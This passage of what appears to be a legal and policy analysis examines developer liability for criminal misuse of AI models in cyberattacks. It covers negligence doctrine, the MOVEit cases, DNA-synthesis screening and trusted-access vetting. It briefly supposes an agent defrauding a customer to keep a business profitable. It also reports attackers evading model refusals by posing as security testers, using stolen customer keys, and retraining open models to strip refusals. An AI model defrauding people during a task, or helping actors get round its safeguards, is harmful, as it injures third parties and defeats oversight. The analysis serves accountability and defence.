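| Chinese state-sponsored espionage | November 2025 | Roughly 30 | Entry in "a small number of cases" |
| Espionage consistent with a Russian state group | September 2026 | More than 20 | E-mail from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 national identity records |
| Chinese-speaking group that included students | September 2026 | Roughly 50 | Student data from an education company, access to a retailer's live systems, citizens' records from a government agency |
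| Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | September 2026 | Not stated | Among much else, data on about 200 customers of a single software company |
| Campaign against AI companies | September 2026 | About 30 in four days | Not stated, but the attackers failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |

These figures cover only what the company noticed and chose to publish. Anthropic calls the 2026 cases notable rather than typical, and it has an interest in looking vigilant. The reports are still strong evidence that developers know what criminals do with their models.

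These cases also show how late a developer may step in. Anthropic banned accounts, passed information to the authorities and, in the ShinyHunters case, contacted victims. By then the thieves often had the data, in one case within hours of getting in. Another attacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. A victim would ask why nobody noticed for a month, and Anthropic could reply that the requests arrived under an honest customer's name and that the customer had left the key exposed.

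### Whether a seller answers for its customers' crimes

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan makes the fullest argument that a duty already exists. Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Its general duty of care does not depend on whether a model counts as a product or whether anybody bought it, so it covers models that a developer gives away, models that thieves copy from the developer's servers, and models that only the developer's staff use. Product liability is a poor substitute in such cases because it applies only to products that a business sells or distributes.

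The general rule is limited in cases of misuse, however. Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's newer summary of the case law, accepts that a company can be careless by making someone else's wrongdoing more likely. But comment h to that section warns against sending every such claim to a jury, since much ordinary business makes wrongdoing a little easier. An eye-catching roadside display may distract a bad driver, some car buyers will drive recklessly, and some adults who buy guns will misuse them. Under the comment, judges should first consider, as a question of duty, whether such sales should expose the seller to lawsuits at all. The comment notes that courts have excused car dealers from checking whether their customers hold a driving licence. A developer can argue that a chatbot subscription is the same sort of sale.

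Some in the industry would exempt general-purpose models from liability altogether. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that liability should attach only to "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs". The same reasoning protects a maker of electric motors, who cannot control whether a customer builds a blender or a bomb. Ramakrishnan, who quotes Ng, thinks Ng's position is indefensible in both law and policy. The rule would mainly help companies that supply a base model for others to build on. It would do less for the developer of Claude Code, because Claude Code is itself an application with a particular purpose, and the developer runs it and can examine the requests.

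Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, predicted that US states would divide over developers' liability for misuse, as they have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings. In their example, a developer releases a system without assessing how criminals might use it and without effective safeguards. A criminal uses it to write a computer worm that he could not otherwise have written, and the worm destroys millions of dollars' worth of property. They think existing law plausibly already makes the developer liable, because a third party's crime ends liability only if it was unforeseeable, and AI companies themselves warn of such crimes. But they add that courts apply foreseeability flexibly and have sometimes shielded gun makers from claims over clearly foreseeable misuse, because the courts thought liability would have bad wider consequences.

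Gun makers have had broad federal immunity since 2005, but AI developers have nothing like it. The closest law they might use is the 1996 one that protects websites from claims over what their users post. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that this law may not help, because a model generates its output itself. That leaves judges to decide how wide the duty is. Ramakrishnan rejects both no liability and unlimited liability but does not say where the boundary lies. He suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early.

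### The case for strict liability

One way around this uncertainty is to hold developers liable for harmful misuse however careful they were. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) cites the companies' own account that their models are getting better at breaking into systems and that safeguards will always be imperfect. In that respect the models resemble blasting, which stays dangerous after every precaution. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, suggests that a victim might recover the whole loss from either the company hosting the model or its user. Juries would no longer have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what was reasonable. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this kind of liability for physical harm, while data theft usually causes financial loss. He hopes judges will stretch the rule or state legislatures will extend it.

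Weil, the Houston law professor, argues that negligence law holds defendants liable only for precautions they failed to take, so a company is not liable for releasing a model whose dangerous behaviour nobody yet knows how to prevent. Renee Henson, another legal scholar, defends strict liability for catastrophic harm in particular. An English court applied the underlying principle in 1880, when it made the owner of a traction engine pay for a hayrick that its sparks had burned. The court reasoned that if a machine's profits could not cover the damage it did, the public was better off without it.

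In reply to Weil, Ramakrishnan argues that the decision to release a model can itself be careless. A drug company breaches its duty by selling a medicine too harmful for anyone to take, even if no warning or extra test would have made it safe. A jury could judge the release of a dangerous model the same way.

Ramakrishnan uses two examples to argue against strict liability for all misuse. In the first, a model teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns enough to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. In the second, a model makes it much easier to send bulk e-mail, and a criminal uses it to spread malicious software to far more computers. Strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases merely for offering the public a good tutor or a good e-mail tool, and he expects virtually every court to refuse to impose it.

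A developer receives only part of the benefit its model brings to users and society, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it would withhold abilities that do more good than harm. For example, if a programmer asked for code that an attacker could also use, a developer facing strict liability would have a reason to refuse even if the programmer was almost certainly honest. Weil and the economist Steven Shavell respond that governments can subsidise useful activities. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general subsidy would not change the developer's calculation about that one request, and a subsidy detailed enough to do so would be very hard to run.

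The tutor and the e-mail tool are weaker objections to a narrower rule that covers only abnormally dangerous abilities, such as attacking a power grid without human help. Ramakrishnan points out that courts usually apply the rule to people who use dangerous things rather than to those who sell them, and that the Third Restatement excludes activities in common use, which may soon include developing such models. He also sees no principled line between a model that attacks by itself, one that finds flaws in complex code and one that finds flaws in simple code, since they differ in how much risk they create, and negligence law already weighs that. This seems his least persuasive point, because legislatures often draw lines across gradually rising risks, as they do with speed limits.

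He adds an argument about bankruptcy. In his example, a developer with assets of $5 billion releases a model whose misuse could cause $200 billion of damage. Without a safety programme, the chance of that damage is 2%. A basic programme costs $10 million and reduces the chance to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and reduces it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and reduces it to 0.1%. Since the developer cannot lose more than it has, its expected liability is the chance of the damage multiplied by $5 billion. The table adds this liability to the cost of each programme, except where the programme would satisfy the court.

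| Safety programme | Strict liability | Negligence, if the court accepts the advanced programme | Negligence, if the court requires the comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

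Under strict liability, the developer's cheapest choice is the basic programme. A negligence rule would lead it to do more only if courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care. But a court that applied the Hand formula exactly would require the comprehensive programme, because moving up from the advanced one costs $150 million and prevents an expected loss of $800 million. The developer would then find it cheapest to stop at the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both stronger programmes, but on his numbers the incentive is too weak to make it adopt the comprehensive one. This argument matters only for disasters, since an ordinary data theft costs far less than a large developer is worth.

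Calo expects courts to refuse strict liability. He told Axios that plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is harder to prove than a strict liability claim, but he thinks a carelessness standard can still push companies towards better practice, as it has in computer security.

### Financial loss and the "remedial black hole"

A court that recognises a duty may still refuse a claim under the economic loss rule. Ramakrishnan uses the term *remedial black hole* for harms that plainly deserve a remedy but get none from negligence law. Suppose a user asks an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent does so by defrauding a customer. Even if the developer carelessly failed to test for such behaviour, the rule could bar the customer's claim, because the customer has lost only money and has no special relationship with the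 developer. In 1931 New York's highest court applied the same rule to accountants whose careless audit had misled a lender. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to the owner of an escaped parrot that seems to give stock tips. The owner would owe nothing to someone who lost money by following the tips, and existing doctrine does not distinguish the two cases.

His solution is a new but limited duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. He bases it partly on promises that many developers have made to governments to guard against such behaviour. He also proposes a *behavioural malfunction* doctrine, under which a claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could put the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have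 to prove that it had been careful. Lior's example of the driverless car that runs a red light rests on the same kind of inference.

These proposals fit hijacked and autonomous agents better than misuse. Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty not to enable other people's fraud, because it would threaten a programmer with liability for teaching coding to a teenager who later became a fraudster. The espionage campaign of 2025 falls in between, since people chose the targets but the model did most of the breaking in. The attackers posed as security professionals doing authorised work. A human consultant deceived this way might have committed no crime, so a test that applies the law as if a person had done what the model did could excuse the developer just when its safeguards had failed. A hospital robbed by a thief would do better to rely on the reasoning in *Dittman* and the other data-breach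 cases, which Choi describes as a notable exception to the economic loss rule, though those cases concern companies that held the data.

### The MOVEit litigation

The closest test of an upstream supplier's duty is the litigation over MOVEit, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software, though it involves no AI. In May 2023 the criminal group Cl0p began exploiting a flaw in the program and stole data from thousands of organisations. Many of the people affected had never heard of Progress. Their employers, banks or hospitals had used MOVEit or hired a contractor that did. Judge Allison Burroughs, a federal judge in Massachusetts, is hearing the resulting lawsuits together.

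On 31 July 2025, in a group of test cases, Burroughs largely denied Progress's motion to dismiss and let claims for negligence, breach of contract and unjust enrichment proceed, according to Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Hagens Berman's *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), from another plaintiffs' firm, adds that negligence claims survived against every group of defendants, including companies that had only used the program. As in *Dittman*, a ruling at this stage does not mean that the defendant was careless. Some of these companies have settled. Law360's *IN RE*, a timeline of the case, lists an $8.5 million settlement between Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary, and more than a million patients, and a $10 million settlement by the National Student Clearinghouse.

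In February 2026 Burroughs narrowed the litigation by dismissing suits filed before 15 August 2023, the day Cl0p published the data. A duty of care did not help these plaintiffs because, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data* (2026), she found that they could not plausibly connect any harm to the breach.

The following month another federal judge let students and teachers sue Movate, an outsourcing firm, over the 2024 breach of PowerSchool, a school software company. Their claims include negligence and careless hiring and supervision. The breach exposed the data of nearly 50 million people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026).

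Both cases help claimants against AI developers because judges were willing to let people sue a supplier over a data theft even though they had no dealings with that supplier. The comparison is limited, though, because Progress sold a program for moving files safely, and the plaintiffs say it failed at that job, whereas a model that writes code for a thief has done what the thief asked. If an attacker hijacked an agent through a weakness in the model itself, the developer would be in much the same position as Progress.

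### What reasonable care could consist of

If a duty exists, a court has to decide what it requires. Choi would not accept ignorance of a widely used technique as an excuse, but would not expect a developer to adopt research not yet established in practice. He also considers the looser test applied to doctors and lawyers, who may follow any recognised school of practice. It would allow different methods to develop while still holding developers liable for obviously unacceptable conduct. Its weakness is that a handful of companies would largely write their own standard, the problem Judge Hand addressed in the tugboat case.

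Before release, a careful developer would test how much help its model gives an attacker, and repeat the test with safeguards switched off or evaded. It would then train the model to refuse plainly criminal requests. Refusals have limits, partly because a thief and someone hired to test a company's defences may make the same request. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) that developers are making "value judgments at societal scale" with no democratic oversight. Attackers also find ways round refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has found weaknesses in every system it has examined, so a single successful evasion is poor evidence that the developer was careless.

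Failures in monitoring and banning accounts are more promising grounds for a claim than flaws in a model's design, because they are much easier to criticise. A developer that hosts its own model can look for suspicious patterns across many requests, suspend an account and watch for the same person's return. A jury could examine when an automated system first flagged an account, when an employee looked at it and when the company closed it. It might find, for example, that a flagged account waited two weeks for an employee to look at it. Some developers also require identity checks for riskier abilities, an arrangement known as trusted access.

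Warning victims would cost a developer the least. The developer may be able to see an attacker's intended targets in its logs before the break-in succeeds, and e-mailing a target's security team costs almost nothing compared with a breach. US law rarely requires anyone to warn a stranger, but California's supreme court made an exception in 1976, when it held that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens to harm. That duty rests on the relationship between therapist and patient, and a developer's relationship with a subscriber is weaker. But a developer is more than a bystander when its own service is carrying out the attack, so a court could reasonably expect it to warn the target promptly once it knows of the attack.

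Two recent statutes may give courts a firmer standard for judging developers' conduct. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to write and publish protocols for preventing the most serious harms. Neither act lets victims sue under it, so any effect on their claims would be indirect. A developer that ignored its own protocol would give a claimant evidence that it knew of a precaution, thought it worthwhile and did not take it. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute aimed to prevent that kind of harm. Compliance helps a defendant but does not usually rule out liability.

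The statutes, however, are a poor match for ordinary data thefts. SB 53 addresses incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, and its definition includes only cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. In Anthropic's cases, people chose the targets. A claimant could cite the act only by analogy, and could allege few violations by a developer whose protocol made few commitments.

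Voluntary standards could fill some of the gap. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that such standards already carry legal weight because US courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. Their main candidate is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Choi is less hopeful about the framework, which leaves thresholds to "human judgment" and states that experts do not agree on how to measure the risks. A jury could not easily use it to decide how quickly a company should have closed an account.

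### Careless entrustment, stolen models and open weights

The seller's defence is weakest when the developer had reason to distrust a particular customer. Under the doctrine of *negligent entrustment*, a person can be liable for the resulting harm if he gives something dangerous to someone he knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. In 1997 Florida's supreme court applied this reasoning to a K-Mart store that had sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. A developer that kept serving an account after its own staff had identified it as criminal would be in a similar position. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that considers a model too dangerous for the public but hands a copy to an outside tester without checking whether the tester's staff can be trusted.

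The same reasoning applies to theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the model and let anyone who has them run it. In 2008 Florida's supreme court, in a case arising from the 2001 anthrax letters, recognised a duty on laboratories holding anthrax to guard against theft by someone who might use it to kill. Ramakrishnan would treat a developer's poor protection of its weights in the same way. The comparison is strongest for a model that could help cause deaths. A court might hesitate if the thief had used the stolen model only to take customer records.

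Developers of open-weight models escape most of these duties because they give up the control on which the duties depend. They cannot monitor requests, close accounts, warn targets or recall downloaded copies. Anyone with modest technical skill can retrain such a model to remove its refusals. If the release is not commercial, product liability almost certainly does not apply either. That leaves only the decision to publish the weights, including whether testing was adequate, and a court would have to weigh that decision against the benefits of open models. Outside researchers can examine these models in ways that hosted ones do not allow, and many security specialists think publicly available tools help defenders more than attackers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open models would have powerful hacking abilities within a year and a half. A US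 victim would find it difficult to collect a judgment from the developers of those models.

Developers who release models for download also have an advantage when victims try to prove their case. A hosted service can log requests, and those logs may connect a particular model with a particular break-in, but victims of an attack that used a downloaded model may never learn which one it was. Ramakrishnan admits that this rewards the riskier form of release, but argues that negligence law offsets the reward because the riskier release is more likely to look careless to a jury. That works only if the victim can identify the developer, which open release makes difficult.

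### Why liability can discourage looking

Ramakrishnan worries most that lawsuits could discourage companies from testing their models for dangerous abilities. A developer that runs such tests, records the results and releases the model anyway has created evidence that it knew the risk. Courts can then add punitive damages for reckless conduct to an ordinary award. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive not to test. Strict liability would not remove this incentive, because evidence that the developer knew the risk would still raise awards, and test results could still help victims prove that the model caused their loss.

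Kierans and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. Drawing on nuclear power, aviation and other industries, they argue that thorough records reduce the liability of responsible companies by showing that they took care. Both effects are real, and which is stronger depends on what the records contain. Records are a good defence if they show that a developer found a danger and fixed it, but they are strong evidence for the plaintiff if they show that it found the danger and released the model on schedule anyway. A company cannot know which of these its records will show when it starts keeping them.

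Anthropic's reports suggest that the risk of lawsuits does not always stop a developer from disclosing misuse, at least when the developer sees an advantage in openness. Anthropic says that it has a responsibility to disclose misuse and that it strengthened its safeguards after each case. Federal courts would not let a claimant use those later improvements to prove earlier carelessness, a rule meant to encourage companies to fix hazards. But the rule does not cover the reports, and a victim's lawyer could quote their dates, methods and numbers of targets. Other developers may publish less about such incidents.

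Ramakrishnan concludes that changing liability rules cannot solve this, and that regulators or independent experts need the power to check how developers investigate risks. SB 53 is a small step in that direction. It requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state and exempts those reports from public-records requests, so a company can inform the authorities without alerting every potential plaintiff. A theft from one hospital would not normally have to be reported, so the developer could choose whether to disclose it.

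## What dual-use biology teaches about controlling access

Courts hearing negligence claims examine a company's precautions only after someone has suffered a loss. The life sciences rely mainly on rules specifying who must check a risky experiment or purchase before it goes ahead. AI developers have begun to do something similar through trusted access, which limits their models' strongest hacking abilities to vetted users.

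### Research of concern

*Dual-use* research can help people or harm them, depending on who uses the results. A study of how a bacterium resists a drug, for example, may lead to a better drug, but it could also help someone who wants the drug to fail. Much of biology is dual-use, so US policy singles out *dual-use research of concern*, work whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or national security.

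The US rules grew out of a dispute over experiments, published in 2012, that had made a dangerous pathogen spread more easily. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) made the agencies that fund research responsible for searching their own projects for work that combined any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with any of seven kinds of experiment, and then agreeing on precautions with the researchers.

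A second policy, issued in 2014, gave universities and other research institutions a formal role. A microbiologist planning federally funded work with a listed bacterium had to report it to a committee of at least five people at her university. The committee decided whether the project was research of concern and had 30 days to notify the funding agency. If the project was of concern, the university had 90 days to draft a plan for reducing the risk, perhaps by changing the experiment or tightening laboratory security. The agency then had 60 days to finalize the plan.

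| Policy | Investigator | Institution | Funding agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Helps the agency assess the project | Helps to plan precautions | Searches its projects for research of concern |
| 2014 | Reports work with listed pathogens and toxins | Decides whether the work is of concern and drafts a plan | Approves the plan |
| 2024 | Reports a wider range of work before receiving money | Reviews the investigator's assessment and drafts a plan | Approves the plan, and sends the riskiest projects to a higher level of government |
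| July 2026 | Weighs risks and benefits before applying, and keeps reassessing the work | Reviews, certifies and monitors the work | Refuses money for banned experiments, and sends possible cases to a government board |

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also aimed to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a pathogen new properties such as the ability to spread more easily.

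The replacement took more than 14 months. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for seven kinds of experiment instead of subjecting them to closer review. Investigators must also name key staff and any foreign collaborators, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up a five-expert review committee, according to *Every Institution With Federal Life Sciences Funding* (2026), a guide from Granted, a company that serves grant applicants.

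The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter rules, said in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the new policy could turn out both too loose and too strict. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Broad definitions of danger are easy to write, but they also stop useful work, and AI developers face the same problem when they define dangerous requests.

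All four policies depend on federal money, so a company that pays for its own experiments can ignore them. The July policy leaves private research to a working group. The main exception is the federal regulations on *select agents*, a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, because those regulations apply to everyone. A laboratory that holds a listed agent must register with the government, and the FBI checks the people who have access. Violations can lead to fines or prison. In 2007 the government suspended Texas A&M University's work with select agents after the university failed to report that a laboratory worker had fallen ill, and the university paid a $1 million penalty the next year.

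### Screening orders for DNA

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences that laboratories send them. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the potential for misuse became plain in 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized a poliovirus, and private groups soon wrote optional screening software for the companies. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Under a 2024 framework, laboratories with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that attested that they screened orders.

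On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main duties. The supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. The screener compares the order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and reports matches to authorities such as the FBI. The supplier must also verify the customer, report any concern it cannot resolve and keep its records for at least eight years.

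The supplier cannot monitor what happens to the DNA after delivery, so responsibility for later use passes to the customer. The health department's guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that customers check the legitimacy of anyone they pass a sequence of concern to, and that everyone involved record the transfer. An investigator can then trace the material from one laboratory to the next.

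This guidance is voluntary, but the November policy is a condition of federal funding. A violation can end an institution's funding at once and make it ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government with triple damages. Whistleblowers can sue under that act and keep part of the money, but the rest goes to the government, so a person injured through a careless sale would receive none of it.

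No US federal law requires a gene synthesis supplier with only private customers to screen anyone. Responsible suppliers therefore compete against firms that save money by skipping the checks, which helps explain why major US synthesis companies have endorsed mandatory screening. A Senate bill described in AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* would cover every company that sells to US customers and add audits. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects US requirements to encourage screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to American buyers.

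There is little evidence that suppliers comply. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* lists companies that attested to the 2024 framework, but these attestations are only the companies' own claims. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a more revealing test in 2023. With the FBI's knowledge, they placed disguised orders for fragments of a dangerous virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Each fragment was harmless alone, and the researchers were trying to evade the checks, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary orders. It is still a poor result, because screening is meant to stop people who disguise their orders.

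*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the goals of staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Nobody appears to have published a reliable compliance rate. NIST's tests should eventually provide one, although its duties under the policy depend on funding.

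### How AI developers vet their users

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called its most capable model for cybersecurity, and announced a vetting programme (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The model refuses plainly criminal requests, such as stealing passwords, and automated monitors look for suspicious activity. These safeguards can also hinder honest security staff, whose requests may resemble criminal ones. Under the programme, individuals prove their identity and companies can apply for whole teams. Researchers who need fewer restrictions can ask to join a smaller group.

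In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a small number of highly vetted defenders. Even they cannot use the service to deploy malicious software or break into systems without permission, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. From 1 June, approved users also had to use phishing-resistant logins. A criminal who steals a vetted user's login bypasses the vetting, and thieves have already used stolen customer keys to run attacks through Claude.

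Anthropic began with a tighter restriction. In April 2026 it withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead gave the model, for defensive work, to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements.

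Later that month Anthropic released its next model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5 for restricted access. Both used the same underlying model, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site, but Fable 5 passed risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker one. A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough to release such abilities to everyone. Rerouting requests avoids part of that difficulty, but the system must still recognise which ones are risky.

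Anthropic reported that the US government then issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both models. Unlike a developer's terms of use, export controls are law, and they apply whatever the developer thinks of a customer. By October, Anthropic was offering qualifying security professionals newer models, including Mythos 5.1, through three access tiers with reduced filtering.

| | DNA suppliers, November 2026 policy | OpenAI's Trusted Access | Anthropic's programmes |
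|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the company vets | Every customer | Security professionals and teams that apply | Maintainers of critical software, and security professionals who apply |
| What it withholds from others | Sequences of concern | Help with riskier security work, and the most permissive models | Mythos models, and lighter filtering |
| What the user takes on | Buying from listed suppliers, if federally funded | Usage rules, and secure logins | Defensive use, and security requirements for Glasswing partners |
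| Who tests the screening | NIST | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Main sanction for the user | Loss of federal funding | Loss of access | Loss of access |

Vetted users mostly promise the developer to use the model lawfully and keep their accounts secure. Glasswing partners also share what they learn, as far as they can. Neither company has described a duty like the DNA customer's to record where dangerous material goes next, although a working method of attack can be just as easy to pass on. Requiring users to log which flaws the model found and who received the details would let investigators trace a leak.

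### Where the comparison fails

DNA screening works partly because a sequence is the same whoever orders it, so a screener can check it against a list, although the list needs regular updating. An AI system that helps a programmer find a software flaw gives a thief the same answer, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to rely much more on knowing the customer. The customer's purpose is even harder to establish, because criminals can pose as security testers.

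Because DNA is delivered physically, a supplier can also hold a parcel for a week while an employee telephones the customer. A model responds in seconds, and defenders need that speed in an emergency. The 2014 research policy gave a university and its funder up to five months to agree on a plan. Attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws before the fixes came out, so a defender who waited even a week for approval would have received help too late.

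In another respect, a model that runs on its developer's computers is easier to control than DNA. The developer can cut off a customer halfway through an attack, while a DNA supplier doesn't know what happens to its product after shipping it. Open-weight models are more like benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Under the November policy, these machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Nobody has shown how to give an open-weight model a similar lock that its user could not remove.

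Biology also has fewer sellers to supervise. A rejected buyer can still try another company, but a rejected attacker can switch AI models within minutes. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. DNA screeners will have to report flagged orders, but no general rule requires AI developers to report rejected applicants to the authorities or to one another. A shared reporting channel would make vetting more useful, though it would need a way for honest applicants to correct mistakes.

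The greatest difference between biology and cybersecurity is how often harm occurs. Biological rules guard against an event that is very rare but might kill thousands of people, so society can accept long delays and many refusals. Criminals attack software every day, and the people who defend it need the same tools. Anthropic reports that roughly 50 Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in less than two months. Everyone who uses the affected software benefits once its maintainers fix those flaws, but a hospital's custom systems benefit only if its own security team gets access to the tools.

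Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools. Suppose 100,000 apply and one in a thousand is a criminal. A check that catches 95% of the criminals but wrongly rejects 2% of honest applicants would keep out 95 criminals and 1,998 honest applicants, or about 21 honest applicants for every criminal. It would also admit five criminals. Five might be far too many in biology, but in cybersecurity that depends on how much the model added to their abilities and how quickly the developer would notice them.

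### Whether passing a screen should protect the provider

Biology provides little guidance on who should pay when screening fails. Incidents are rare, and no US court seems to have decided whether a gene-synthesis company must compensate victims of a customer's misuse. The Florida ruling on the 2001 anthrax letters comes closest, but it concerned a laboratory's duty to guard its stock against theft. An executive policy cannot override state negligence law, so a DNA supplier that follows the November policy will have good evidence of care but no immunity.

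An AI developer could use its vetting records in the same way, as evidence that it had been careful. A safe harbour would go further and block some or all claims against a developer that had screened its customer properly. The best argument for a safe harbour is that it would make developers more willing to give small defenders access. If every approval carries an open-ended risk of lawsuits, a developer has good reason to admit Cisco and JPMorganChase and refuse a two-person firm that tests the security of rural hospitals. A safe harbour would also encourage developers that now do little vetting to do more.

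Through the SAFETY Act of 2002, Congress limited the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism products approved by the Department of Homeland Security. After a terrorist attack, a seller can seek this protection, which caps its liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry and rules out punitive damages. The protection applies only to attacks that the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined to be acts of terrorism, so it would not help with an ordinary data theft.

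Two Supreme Court rulings on medical devices suggest how demanding the screening should be. In 2008 the Court held that full federal approval of a high-risk device blocks most state-law claims over its safety, and noted that regulators spent about 1,200 hours on each application. In 1996 it had refused that protection to a device approved through a shorter route, which took about 20 hours. Both rulings interpreted one statute, but the reasoning also fits AI, since victims should lose their claims only if someone else has examined the risk thoroughly. OpenAI and Anthropic set their own criteria and check their own applicants, much as DNA suppliers did until the White House decided that the suppliers' own attestations were not enough.

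The federal government's latest proposal would reward reporting rather than screening. In November 2026 the White House's AI task force discussed letting operators of critical infrastructure disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a think tank's newsletter, reports that the task force recommended agencies give companies at least 12 months of leniency if they voluntarily report flaws and incidents in good faith. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes the leniency as covering AI companies whose own models carry out attacks, which would make it much broader. In both accounts the leniency would come from regulators, so a breached firm or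 its customers could still sue.

If screening its customers shielded a developer from all liability, the developer would have less reason to monitor them once they were admitted. Suppose a small security-testing firm passes every check, then a thief steals its login and uses the model to rob a hospital. The developer's monitors flag the account on the second day, but no employee looks at it until the eleventh. The developer was right to admit the firm but careless in taking so long to check the flag. A sensible safe harbour would protect the developer from liability for admitting a customer, if an outside body had tested its screening, but not for ignoring later warnings.

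Even that limited protection would move part of the loss to someone else. If the developer acted on the warning within an hour but the thief had already copied the records, the hospital could seek compensation only from the testing firm, which may have been careless with its login but may also have almost no money. Developers could reduce that problem by requiring proof of insurance before granting the riskiest access, but unless cover was cheap, this would exclude some of the small firms that the protection was meant to help.

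## What an agent operator owes

A customer that passes a developer's vetting becomes an operator when it deploys the model as an agent. If the agent breaks into another company's network or hands personal data to a thief, the injured party will probably sue the operator first. The operator is usually easy to find, because the intrusion came from its accounts or the victims are its customers. It also chose the agent's task, tools, credentials and level of supervision, which are the decisions a court can examine most easily.

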